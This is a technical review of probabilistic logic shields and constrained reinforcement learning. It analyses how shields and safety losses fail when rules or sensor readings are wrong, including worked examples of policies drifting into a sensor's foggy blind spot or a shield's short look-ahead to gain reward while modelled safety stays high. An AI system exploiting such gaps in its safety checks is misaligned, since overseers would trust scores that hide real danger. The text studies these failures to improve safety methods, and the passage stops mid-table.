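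A policy that is safe with probability 0.99 at each step has only a 13 percent chance of staying safe for 200 steps. Chatterji and Acar point out that a probabilistic logic shield raises safety only on average and doesn't guarantee it at each step.

A shield can instead be designed to limit the total risk, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that any such shield must sometimes interfere with an acceptable policy. Suppose an agent is equally likely to arrive in either of two rooms, each with a lever that causes certain disaster, and the designer will accept a 50 percent risk. A policy that pulls the lever in only one room is acceptable, but a policy that pulls it in both is not. The shield's decision depends only on the room where the agent has arrived. If it allows the lever in both rooms, it permits a policy that exceeds the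 limit, and if it forbids either lever, it interferes with the acceptable policy that pulls only that one.

Heck and colleagues also show that a common type of probabilistic shield, which blocks any action that increases risk by more than a set factor, does not guarantee a limit on total risk. Yang and colleagues' shield reweights actions instead of blocking them, but it also treats each state separately.

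### Convergence with perfect information

The second guarantee is that training converges to an optimal policy "given perfect safety information in all states". With perfect information, each action is known to be safe or unsafe, so X is always 0 or 1 and X² equals X. The shielded policy's modelled safety, E[X²] / E[X], is therefore exactly 1, and the safety loss is zero. Training then reduces to an ordinary policy gradient applied to the shielded policy, for which a standard convergence theorem already exists.

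The condition is demanding because the argument no longer applies once a sensor reports an obstacle with probability 0.8, and probabilistic shields exist to handle that kind of uncertainty. With neural networks, following the correct gradient can also lead to a policy that is better only than similar policies. Chatterji and Acar adapted the method to Q-learning, which learns the value of each action. They proved convergence for values stored in a table or computed by a linear function, and describe convergence for neural networks as an open question.

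### Actual violations in three games

Neither guarantee determines how often a trained policy will crash, so that has to be measured in experiments. Yang and colleagues used three games, each with an easier and a harder version. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a 15-by-15 grid while avoiding stationary fires. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, a car must complete a lap without driving on the grass, although the reward doesn't penalize grass directly.

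The researchers trained every agent for 600,000 steps with five random seeds and counted the actual violations. The unshielded agent used PPO, a policy gradient algorithm. The table shows violations over all of training, scaled to between 0 and 1, for agents with perfect safety sensors.

| Game | No shield | Traditional shield | Probabilistic shield only | Safety loss only | Shield and safety loss |
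|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Stars, slippery | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Car Racing | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Car Racing, more curves | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

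Yang and colleagues report that the full method had 50.2 percent fewer violations than PPO, though the averages in the table work out to 57 percent fewer. Rewards were almost the same, at 0.64 for both on a scale from 0 to 1. Violations fell in all six environments, so the shielded agents did more than learn to score as safe under the safety model.

Perfect sensors eliminated violations only in the easier version of Stars. In the slippery version, a move sometimes carries the agent sideways, so it can land in the fire even when the shield has the fire's exact location.

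The tests of the separate parts are more informative about gaming. In Stars and Pacman, most of the improvement came from the shield. In the easier version of Car Racing, the shield alone barely helped, while the safety loss alone reduced violations from 0.60 to 0.14. (This agent presumably still learned from the reward, since it had the highest return in that environment.) Training on modelled safety therefore reduced measured violations there, even though the car's sensors did not capture its inertia.

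Adding the safety loss to the shield never increased violations in these results. However, the researchers tried five values of α, including 0, which removes the safety loss, and chose the one with the fewest violations in each environment. This comparison was therefore very unlikely to show an increase in violations, even if the loss can cause one.

The results for other values of α are less reassuring. With slightly noisy sensors, raising α from 1 to 5 increased violations in all six environments. In the easier version of Stars, they rose from 0.01 to 0.50. Reward also fell in all six, so the agents were not trading safety for reward. They may have gamed the specification, or an excessive penalty may simply have disrupted learning. A rise in modelled safety alongside the violations would be strong evidence of gaming, but Yang and colleagues list only reward and violations for each α.

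### Shielding longer behaviours

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* addresses the problem of looking only one step ahead by applying the shield to options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. The policy chooses an option and follows it to the end. The shield reweights options with the same formula that Yang and colleagues use for actions, so it needs a model of how safe each option is.

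*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* defines the safety of an option as the average, over the ways it might unfold, of the product of the modelled safety of its steps. An option with three steps that are safe with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.8 is thus safe with probability 0.72. Computing the average directly would require a model of how the world changes, so a second network, called a critic, learns to estimate it from experience. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate towards

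P(safe | s, a) × [ β + (1 − β) × (the critic's estimate in the next state) ]

where β is the probability that the option ends in the next state. For example, if a step is safe with probability 0.99, the option is certain to continue, and the critic's estimate for the next state is 0.8, the target is 0.792.

If every option ends within N steps, these equations have exactly one solution, and applying them repeatedly to all states reaches it after at most N rounds. By then every possible path has ended, so the initial guess no longer affects the result. The solution doesn't depend on how the policy chooses between options, so the policy can't change an option's true modelled safety. It does affect which states the critic learns about.

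The critic's targets come entirely from the one-step shield and the critic's own estimates, not from actual crashes. If the rules omit a hazard, the critic will learn that driving through it is safe and will extend the error to every option that leads there.

The researchers tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, with 500,000 training steps and ten seeds. On the large map, the agent had to take a long detour around a military zone and, during school hours, around pedestrians. On a smaller map, the agent had a 30 percent chance at each step of repeating its previous move instead of making the one it chose.

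They trained the critic either beforehand or alongside the policy. On the large map, the pretrained critic led to almost no violations. The critic trained alongside the policy led to 87 percent fewer violations than options without a safety method, and 83 percent fewer than a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty for violations during training to keep them within a limit. On the smaller map, the pretrained critic led to 99 percent fewer violations than the Lagrangian method and 98 percent fewer than Yang and colleagues' one-step shield. The critic trained alongside the policy led to 80 percent fewer violations than the Lagrangian method and 75 percent fewer than the one-step shield.

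In tuning runs with the chosen settings, the Lagrangian method had 773 violations on the large map and 77 on the smaller one. If the main runs were similar, the critic trained alongside the policy had roughly 130 and 15. The last two figures are more reliable to use when collecting data to pretrain a critic would itself be dangerous.

Violation counts can mislead when considered without task performance. The one-step shield also had few violations on the large map, but its agent never learned to reach the goal. The Lagrangian setting with the fewest violations there, 206, earned no reward, so the researchers chose among the settings that solved the task.

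Results on the smaller map give some evidence that learning can compensate for an incomplete specification. The map's ProbLog program predicts where each chosen move leads but omits the repeated moves. The critic can learn the effects of those moves from experience, which probably explains much of its advantage over the one-step shield.

But the experiment couldn't have detected a policy that games the rules. The researchers assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors free of noise, and they counted only violations of the safety specification, so they would have missed any hazard it left out.

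## What happens when the shield's rules or probabilities are wrong?

A probabilistic logic shield can make a policy safer even when its probabilities are wrong, because it only compares the actions available in a given state. It helps as long as it tends to rate safer actions higher. Training can undo this benefit if the actions that the shield wrongly rates as safe also earn more reward, because the policy will learn to take them.

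### When a wrong shield still helps

For each action a, let P(a) be the modelled probability that the action is safe and Q(a) the true probability. The shield multiplies the base policy's probability of each action by P(a) and divides by the average, E[P]. The shielded policy's measured safety is therefore

Σₐ π(a) × P(a) × Q(a) / E[P] = E[PQ] / E[P]

The covariance of P and Q is E[PQ] − E[P] × E[Q]. It is positive when actions with an above-average P tend to have an above-average Q. Substituting it gives

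measured safety with the shield = E[Q] + Cov(P, Q) / E[P]

E[Q] is the measured safety of the base policy, so the shield raises measured safety when the covariance is positive and lowers it when the covariance is negative. In the earlier example of a car with another vehicle alongside on its right, the covariance is −0.042 and E[P] is 0.592. The shield therefore lowers measured safety by 0.07, from 0.80 to 0.73.

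An error that affects every action in the same proportion cancels out. If every P is half what it should be, the shielded policy is unchanged. The safety loss rises by a constant, ln 2, so the reported loss is wrong but its gradient is still correct. Errors do harm when they overstate the safety of some actions more than others.

### A sensor that misses the obstacle

In the car example, the perception network gave a probability of 0.8 to an obstacle in front. Suppose 0.8 is correct, but the sensor now reads 0.1, perhaps because of fog. The modelled safety of accelerating rises from 0.28 to 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91, and nothing else changes.

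| Action | Base policy | Modelled safety | True safety | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

With the correct reading, the shield raises measured safety from 0.592 to 0.763. With the wrong reading, the shield raises it only to 0.595, while modelled safety is 0.911. If the reading falls below about 0.08, the covariance turns negative. At a reading of zero, measured safety is 0.58, slightly lower than with no shield.

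Now suppose training rewards speed until the policy always accelerates. The shield has no other action to shift probability to, so modelled safety is 0.91 and measured safety is 0.28. Measured safety has fallen by more than half since training began, but modelled safety has hardly changed. This fits the definition of specification gaming, because the misreading lets the policy earn more reward while the car becomes more dangerous.

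The safety loss does little to prevent this. A small increase in the policy's score for accelerating raises the loss by 0.15 times as much with the correct reading, but by only 0.0008 times as much with the wrong one, so even a slight reward for speed will outweigh the penalty. With the wrong reading, the loss also discourages turning right, which is safe 80 percent of the time, about 27 times as strongly as accelerating, which is safe 28 percent of the time.

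### Frozen and trainable sensors

Yang and colleagues froze their sensor networks, so training could change only the policy. If the sensor networks are also trained, both parts of the training objective can change their readings.

The reward has the more direct effect. When accelerating earns more reward than expected, training raises the logarithm of the shielded probability of accelerating. In the car example, where the correct reading for the probability of an obstacle is 0.8, that logarithm falls at a rate of 2.45 per unit increase in the reading. Training therefore lowers the reading, and the shield then does less to reduce the probability of accelerating.

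A safety loss on the base policy always pushes the reading down, as in the report's opening example. Yang and colleagues' loss applies to the shielded policy, where a higher reading makes accelerating look more dangerous but also makes the shield avoid it more. With the earlier base policy, the second effect is stronger when the reading exceeds 0.69, so training pushes the reading towards 1 above that point and towards 0 below it. If the base policy accelerates 90 percent of the time, the turning point rises to 0.87, and training starts to lower a correct reading of 0.8.

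Either way, the reading moves towards certainty for reasons unrelated to the road. For the original base policy, a reading of 0 also scores better than a reading of 1, with a modelled safety of 0.96 compared with 0.83. Continued training on labelled images would oppose this drift, at least on similar images.

Freezing the sensors prevents the drift but preserves any errors they already have. Yang and colleagues trained their sensors on 2,000 to 3,000 randomly generated images per game and required more than 99 percent accuracy on 100 others. A sensor that misreads 3 percent of images has about a 5 percent chance of passing this test, which allows no mistakes. The random images may also differ from those the agent sees once it has learned to play and spends its time in particular parts of the game.

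### Drawn to the fog

A policy can also exploit a frozen sensor by going where the sensor fails. Suppose the car reaches a junction where both roads have an obstacle ahead eight times out of ten. The sensor reads 0.8 on one road, where visibility is good, and 0.1 on the other, which is foggy. With the same base policy on both roads, the shielded car behaves as follows.

| Road | Probability of accelerating | Modelled safety | Measured safety |
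|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Foggy | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

If accelerating is rewarded, the policy gets about twice as much reward per step on the foggy road. Reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so the policy learns to turn into the fog. The safety loss doesn't counteract this, because it scores each state separately and both turns are safe at the junction. As the policy changes, average modelled safety rises while measured safety falls.

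If crashes reduce the agent's reward, that loss can counteract errors in the shield. In Yang and colleagues' Stars game, running into a fire ends the episode, so an agent that relies on a faulty fire sensor loses the stars it would have collected later. Their car racing game, by contrast, has no penalty for driving on grass. Shield errors are most dangerous when only the safety model accounts for the hazard.

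### Two readings, one strip of grass

ProbLog treats the basic facts in a program as independent, so a shield can be wrong even when each sensor reading is right. In Yang and colleagues' program for the racing car, accelerating is unsafe if there is grass on exactly one side.

Suppose the car is at the edge of the track, but its perception network can't tell which edge. It gives probability 0.5 to grass on the left and 0.5 to grass on the right. Both probabilities are reasonable. Exactly one side is grass, so accelerating is certain to be unsafe under the rule. But the program also gives probability 0.25 to grass on both sides and 0.25 to grass on neither, so it calculates the safety of accelerating as 0.5 when the true value is 0.

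The shield still ranks the actions correctly, because it rates braking at 1 and turning at 0.75. But it lowers the policy's score for accelerating by only ln 2, or 0.69, whereas a correct program would rule acceleration out. ProbLog would let a designer who noticed the problem replace the two facts with a single choice between "left" and "right". The perception network would then have to output a probability for each combination, as in the remedy for overconfident reasoning shortcuts.

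### Errors in working shields

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, imperfect sensors made little difference. Averaged over the six environments, violations with the full method were 0.34 with perfect sensors and 0.33 with learned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The traditional shield also did no worse with the learned sensors. However, the learned sensors were accurate, so these results are weak evidence about what happens when a sensor is consistently wrong in one kind of situation. A policy would need that kind of error to exploit the sensor.

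The car's inertia, which the sensors don't capture, was a more serious source of error. Even with perfect sensors, cars with the traditional shield had more violations than cars with no shield. Yang and colleagues put the increase at 18 percent, though their figures for the two tracks average 31 percent. They argue that an agent with incomplete sensors has to take some risks to learn, and that a shield that treats sensor readings as certain prevents this. Cars with the probabilistic shield used the same sensors and rules but had fewer violations than cars with no shield on both tracks.

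The printed program for the car is also missing a rule. It includes a sensor for grass in front, but no rule uses it. The two rules that define danger apply only when there is grass on one side and none on the other. A car surrounded by grass therefore has a modelled safety of 1 whatever it does, so the safety loss does not train the policy to return to the track.

A policy could get a perfect safety score by driving all the way onto the grass. The trained cars evidently didn't do this much, since training on the safety loss alone sharply reduced violations. They probably avoided the grass because they earned reward by following the track. However, weighting the safety loss very heavily increased violations, and cars stranded on the grass are one possible reason.

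Looking only one step ahead is another error. The researchers measured the effect of correcting it by giving Pacman agents shields that looked one, two or three steps ahead.

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Seconds per evaluation | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
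| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | not trained | not trained |

A more accurate safety model led to fewer violations and slightly more reward. Much of the danger that remained under the one-step shield therefore came from the model's short look-ahead, which did not benefit the agents. But designers can't simply keep extending the look-ahead, because the computation needed to evaluate the circuit grows too quickly.

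### A high score from a weak shield

Chatterji and Acar tested two sets of rules, one of which deliberately left out part of the other. Two agents on a grid can harvest plants for a small reward or hunt a stag together for a large one. An agent that hunts a stag alone is penalized. The weak shield promotes cooperation only when both agents are near a stag, while the strong shield promotes it wherever they are. The figures are averages per episode.

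| Agents | Modelled safety | Joint hunts | Penalties for hunting alone | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | none | 0.1 | 5.5 | 14 |
| Weak shield | 0.96 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 68 |
| Strong shield | 0.95 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 387 |

The weakly shielded agents had a slightly higher modelled safety but hunted together only a sixth as often. Each group's safety was calculated using its own shield, so the weakly shielded agents' score didn't include the opportunities that their shield's rules left out. A designer who saw only their score of 0.96 would have no reason to look for a better rule.

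This gap between the score and the intended behaviour isn't good evidence of gaming. Joint hunts increased a great deal even with the weak shield. The agents may have learned only what the rules required. The rise in penalties for hunting alone would matter more if the designers had wanted to avoid risk, but they wanted cooperation.

A wrong rule can also do harm because the agents obey it. In another of Chatterji and Acar's games, five players can contribute to a common pot, which the game multiplies and divides equally among them. The researchers shielded some players so that they always contributed. When the average multiplier was 0.5, contributions lost half their value on average, and average rewards fell as the number of shielded players rose. The shield also led unshielded players to contribute more if they shared network weights with shielded ones.

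### The missing experiment

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Chatterji and Acar set out to test for gaming. A direct test would be to put a known error in a shield, train a policy with it, and compare modelled safety with measured safety during training. No published study of probabilistic logic shields appears to have done this.

Two recent papers come close to testing a shield whose rules or probabilities are wrong. One of them, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), deliberately reduces sensor confidence to 80 percent. In another test, it uses learned sensors that miss events and report false ones, and the agents learn poor policies. But those sensors are used to track the agent's progress on a task, not its safety.

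The other is *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, whose rules for the smaller map leave out the agent's tendency to repeat its previous move. The program always treats stopping as safe, but an agent that has just moved towards a pedestrian and chooses to stop has a 30 percent chance of moving forward again. If the pedestrian is in the next cell, the true probability that stopping is safe is therefore 0.7, not the 1 that the program assigns. This error probably contributed to the one-step shield's violations. The agents gained nothing by stopping next to pedestrians, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy would learn to exploit such an error when doing so increased its reward.

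### A profitable blind spot

The closest evidence for that comes from *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), which uses a shield that blocks actions instead of reweighting them. In its crossroads environment, the agent chooses between two roads and follows the chosen one for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but can lead to an unsafe state. The shield is meant to allow an action only if the agent can then stay safe with probability at least 0.95 over a fixed number of steps. In another environment, gravity, the agent visits a series of checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later ones are more dangerous.

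The researchers varied how far ahead the shield looked and ran each setting 100 times. The table gives the average reward and the percentage of unsafe episodes under the final policy.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe (%) | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1 | 30.35 | 99.2 |
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1 | 24.61 | 47.1 |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1 | 22.16 | 21.5 |
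| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1 | 13.55 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0 | 8.27 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0 | 1.24 | 1.5 |

At the crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead protected the agent no better than having no shield. The agent took the dangerous road because it offered a higher reward, and then could not turn back. When the shield looked 100 steps ahead, the agent took the safe road. Only the look-ahead changed between the two settings, so the dangerous choice depended on the shield's failure to look far enough ahead. Training also penalized the agents for unsafe outcomes, but the higher reward outweighed the penalty.

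This barely fits the definition of specification gaming. The policy behaved exactly as an unshielded one would, and it did not have to find the shield's blind spot because the profitable behavior happened to fall within it. The agents also learned by Q-learning, with no gradient through the safety specification. The result is still relevant to differentiable shields, because reward can lead a policy into a blind spot whether or not the shield has a gradient.

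### Guarding against every plausible probability

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) acknowledged that the validity of a shield's results depends only on the quality of its model. Several 2026 papers address this by replacing each uncertain probability with a range.

Relying on a single estimate of each action's risk can lead a shield to favour an action that looked safe only by luck. Suppose a designer tries each of ten actions 20 times, and every action really has a 10 percent chance of causing a crash. The chance that at least one action never causes a crash in these trials is 73 percent. A shield built on the observed frequencies would rate that action as perfectly safe and favour it over the others, even though it is just as dangerous.

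A confidence interval allows for this. The standard 95 percent interval for an event that never occurred in 20 trials runs from 0 to 17 percent, which includes the true value. To be 95 percent confident about all ten actions at once, the designer has to raise the upper limit to 26 percent. After 200 trials without a crash, that limit falls to 3 percent.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) built a shield on such intervals. They sampled the outcomes of each action in each state and computed an interval for the probability of every possible next state. The shield assumes that an adversary picks the worst probabilities within the intervals.

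The shield also keeps a budget for the total risk. If the designer accepts a 5 percent chance of breaking the rule, the agent starts with a budget of 0.05. The shield allows an action only if the agent can divide its remaining budget among the possible next states so that the average share, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, doesn't exceed what is left. An agent that has used up its budget must follow a policy that adds no risk. The researchers proved that every policy the shield allows stays within the limit, provided the true probabilities lie within the intervals.

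They compared this shield with one built on point estimates, which uses the observed frequencies as the probabilities. The tests covered two versions each of Pacman, a grid with bombs, and a media-streaming task, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout. The point-estimate shields frequently missed it with small and moderate samples, although their agents often earned high rewards.

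Gaming would produce high reward and missed safety targets. So would point-estimate shields that mistakenly allowed more risk, if the policies took that risk without singling out the shields' errors. Comparing the actions the trained policies favoured with the actions whose risk the estimates understated would help separate the two explanations.

Because robust shields are cautious, they reduce the agents' reward when there are few samples. In the slippery version of Pacman, the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the target. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so one failure was enough to lower the measured rate to 93 percent, below the 95 percent required in ordinary Pacman. The researchers averaged many such evaluations over training and three random seeds.

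### Ranges for sensor errors

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume the agent knows which state it is in. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, instead apply intervals to perception, using labelled data to estimate how often the sensors give each reading in each true state.

Their worked example translates easily to the car. Suppose the probability that the road is clear is between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor reads "clear" 70 to 90 percent of the time when the road is clear, and 20 to 40 percent of the time when there is an obstacle. If it now reads "clear", the lowest probability that the road really is clear is

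0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

The highest probability is 0.87, but the lowest is below 0.6. A shield that requires the lowest to be at least 0.6 will block the car from accelerating. If the shield used the midpoint of each range, it would get 0.73 and let the car accelerate.

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways that sensor errors can change after the designer has collected the data. A new policy may visit different states, which changes the overall error rate but not the rate within each state. Their method allows for this because it estimates a separate rate for each state. The rates within states may also change, for example because the camera gets dirty, and the intervals around the estimated rates cover this only if the new rates still fall inside them.

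On the foggy road, whether the shield can allow for fog depends on the list of states. If "foggy" is part of the state, the designer can measure the sensor's errors in fog, and the shield can allow for them. If the list contains only "obstacle" and "clear", the sensor's error rate for "obstacle" is an average over conditions with and without fog. A policy that learns to seek out fog then raises the error rate for "obstacle", possibly beyond the interval.

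Scarbro and Mangal tested their shields and variants of them on four simulated control tasks, including taxiing an aircraft along a runway. These shields were safer than existing alternatives, but the version with the full guarantee was too slow for the largest models.

### Shields that relearn their model

Brorholt and colleagues' shield starts with the possible transitions but not their probabilities. After every 1,000 training episodes, it recomputes intervals for those probabilities from the agent's experience. If no action meets the safety threshold, the shield allows any action within 1 percentage point of the safest one.

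Relearning the risk estimates helps counter gaming. A policy that exploits an underestimated risk visits the dangerous states often, so data about those states accumulate fastest and the estimate improves for the states being exploited. However, this correction requires real accidents, and the shield has to record them as accidents.

The policy also affects the shield in an unwanted way. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, agents with the adaptive shield earned slightly more reward than agents whose shield knew the true probabilities, apparently by taking slightly more risk. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agents visited profitable states more often, which narrowed the shield's probability intervals there. Because the shield uses the worst case within each interval, these states looked safer than less familiar ones. The shield then kept the agent on an imperfect route even though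 a safer one might have existed.

Updating the shield more often made the final policy less safe on this task. With an update every 2,000 episodes, 7.0 percent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, compared with 12.9 percent with an update every 250. Early updates may commit the agent to a route before it has explored the alternatives. To encourage exploration, the researchers let the agent ignore the shield and act at random 5 percent of the time during training, which would be hard to accept in a real car.

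### What lies outside the intervals

A confidence interval covers the uncertainty in a probability that the designer thought to estimate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that sampling alone cannot prove that a transition never happens, however many times the agent tries an action. They therefore assume either that the designer knows every possible transition or that no transition is rarer than some known minimum. The guarantee may not cover a hazard rarer than that minimum.

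A missing rule is harder to deal with, because better probability estimates can't fix it. The safety rule for Pacman only forbids Pacman and the ghost from occupying the same cell. If the maze also had a pit that the designers forgot to include in the rule, the shield would count falling into it as safe, even if sampling showed exactly how often that happens. A wrong grounding has the same problem. If the perception network labels pedestrians as red lights, the intervals for "pedestrian" describe the wrong thing, and more data of the same kind will only make them narrower.

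## Does making safety a constraint instead of a penalty prevent gaming?

The crossroads experiment showed that a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty for danger. Many researchers prefer a limit on danger that applies however large the reward is. This prevents one kind of unsafe behaviour, but training can only enforce the limit on the danger that the safety model estimates. If that estimate is too low, a policy can stay within the limit and still be dangerous. The most promising remedy is to use an independent measurement to set how strictly training enforces the limit.

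### A limit and a multiplier

A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement learning problem in which the agent receives costs as well as rewards, and each cost has a limit. A cost might be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. With one cost, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit.

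The usual way to solve this is to combine both parts into one function, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is a price on each unit of cost above the limit. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C(π) − d))

where η is a step size. The price rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it, but never drops below zero.

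A fixed penalty, J_R(π) − w × J_C(π), has nearly the same form, but the designer has to choose the weight w in advance. Suppose the car can accelerate, which earns 1 point, or brake, which earns nothing. As before, accelerating causes a crash 72 percent of the time. The designer will accept a crash rate of 10 percent, so the car may accelerate up to 14 percent of the time.

With a fixed penalty weight w, accelerating is worth 1 − 0.72w on average. If w is below 1.39, the best policy always accelerates, and if w is above 1.39, it never does. No weight makes the policy the designer wants the only best one. If the reward for speed doubles, so does the break-even weight, and a penalty that used to prevent acceleration may no longer do so.

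The multiplier λ reaches this value automatically. Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the policy always switches to whichever action is worth more. At first the car accelerates every time, so the crash rate exceeds the limit by 0.62 and λ rises by 0.31 per update. After five updates λ is 1.55 and the car starts braking. The crash rate is now 0.10 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.05 per update until accelerating is worth more again. Over many of these cycles, the car accelerates 14 percent of the time and the crash rate averages 10 percent.

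But neither policy in the cycle is what the designer wanted, because one crashes 72 percent of the time and the other never moves. Real policies change more gradually, but Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that the method guarantees only that the averages of the policy and multiplier settle at a solution, not that the final ones do. The multiplier also reacts only after the policy has exceeded the limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prefer shields in safety-critical settings partly because the method doesn't guarantee safety at any given time.

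### The right limit on the wrong number

All of this assumes that the crash rate used in the update is the true one. When fog causes sensor errors, as in the earlier example, the safety model predicts a crash rate of 9 percent for a car that always accelerates. That is within the 10 percent limit, so the multiplier falls to zero and stays there. The true crash rate is 72 percent, but training does nothing to reduce it.

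A fixed penalty would probably fail here too. A weight of 2 is enough to deter the car from accelerating in clear weather, but in fog the penalty is only 2 × 0.09 = 0.18, so accelerating is still worth 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. If accelerating earned only 0.15 points, however, the fixed penalty would deter it, whereas a multiplier of zero would not.

A stricter limit helps only if the designer knows how large the error is. In this example the true crash rate is always eight times the modelled one, so keeping the true rate below 10 percent requires a modelled limit of 1.25 percent. If the error varies from place to place, no single adjustment is right everywhere.

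The constraint can even reward the policy for going where the model is wrong. The limit lets the car accelerate 14 percent of the time on a clear road and all the time on a foggy one, so a policy that can choose its road will earn about seven times as much reward in the fog. The total cost in a constrained process includes everything that follows an action, unlike Yang and colleagues' safety loss, so turning into the fog looks both more rewarding and safer per unit of speed.

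A constraint does reduce the incentive to game the safety model in one way. A heavy fixed penalty keeps pushing the policy towards better safety scores long after it is safe enough, so it keeps favouring any behaviour that the model wrongly scores as extremely safe. With a constraint, this pressure disappears once the constraint's multiplier falls to zero. The remaining danger is that the reward can draw the policy into unsafe behaviour that the model rates as acceptable.

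### Letting the true constraint set the price

Lagrangian training updates the policy using the gradient of the cost, so the policy's cost must be differentiable. It updates the multiplier using only the cost's value, which could come from counting crashes. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) uses this difference in a method called the proxy-Lagrangian.

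A classifier can be trained under constraints on counts, such as how often it gives a positive answer to members of a particular group. A count doesn't change when the network's weights move slightly, except when an answer flips, so its gradient is almost always zero. The common solution is to replace the count with a surrogate that has a useful gradient, such as the hinge, which rises steadily with the classifier's score instead of jumping from 0 to 1. But if training also uses the surrogate to set the constraint's multiplier, it enforces the limit on the surrogate rather than on the count.

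In the proxy-Lagrangian, the two halves pursue different objectives. With one constraint, they are:

- The network minimises λ₀ × (loss) + λ₁ × (surrogate cost − limit).
- The multipliers maximise λ₁ × (true cost − limit).

The weights λ₀ and λ₁ are never negative and always add up to 1. While the true cost exceeds the limit, weight shifts from λ₀ to λ₁, so the constraint has more influence on the network's training. Once the true cost is below the limit, weight shifts back to λ₀ and the network's ordinary loss regains influence.

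Cotter and colleagues proved that the result nearly satisfies the true constraint on average, with a violation of at most ε / λ̄₀. Here λ̄₀ is the average weight on the loss, and ε measures how much the choice of multipliers could have been improved in hindsight. With a suitable algorithm, ε shrinks as training continues. The ordinary loss is nearly as low as that of the best network that satisfies the surrogate constraint.

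The solution is a mixture of networks saved during training, from which the system picks one at random for each input. Cotter and colleagues showed how to reduce the mixture to at most one more network than there are constraints. A mixture is awkward for a safety limit because it can meet the limit on average while containing a dangerous policy, as with the car that alternates between always accelerating and always braking.

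Their main test of the idea used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The constraint covered women, men, Black people and white people. Among people who do earn that much, the classifier had to give each of these groups a positive answer at 95 percent or more of the overall rate. The table shows the ratio for the two groups that fell short without the constraint.

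| What sets the multiplier | Test error (%) | Women: training, test (%) | Black people: training, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2 | 88.9, 89.5 | 82.8, 81.6 |
| Surrogate | 15.5 | 104, 106 | 105, 111 |
| True count | 14.2 | 95.0, 94.4 | 95.0, 94.9 |

When the constraint was enforced using the surrogate, the classifier overshot the requirement by up to 16 percentage points and made more errors. When the true count was used instead, the classifier met the requirement almost exactly on the training data, missed it slightly on new data, and was as accurate as the unconstrained classifier.

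The surrogate in this experiment was too cautious. Cotter and colleagues chose one that could never understate how badly a network violated the real constraint, so any network that satisfied the surrogate also satisfied the real constraint. A policy can game a safety specification only where the specification understates the violation, so the experiment shows a benefit in accuracy but doesn't test protection against gaming.

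### Results on seven datasets

The longer study *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) compared these methods on seven datasets. Three of them show how much the results vary. In the first, the classifier predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and no group's rate of positive predictions among actual reoffenders may exceed the overall rate by more than 5 percentage points. In the second, it identifies listings that describe the same business, with a minimum success rate in each of 16 countries and similar requirements for chains and independent businesses. In the third, it identifies searches that call for a map, and it must be at least as accurate as Google's existing classifier in each of ten regions. The figures are for mixtures of networks on test data, and the violation reported is that of the most violated constraint.

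| Task | Violation in points: no constraint | Surrogate sets multiplier | True count sets multiplier | Error (%): no constraint | Surrogate sets multiplier | True count sets multiplier |
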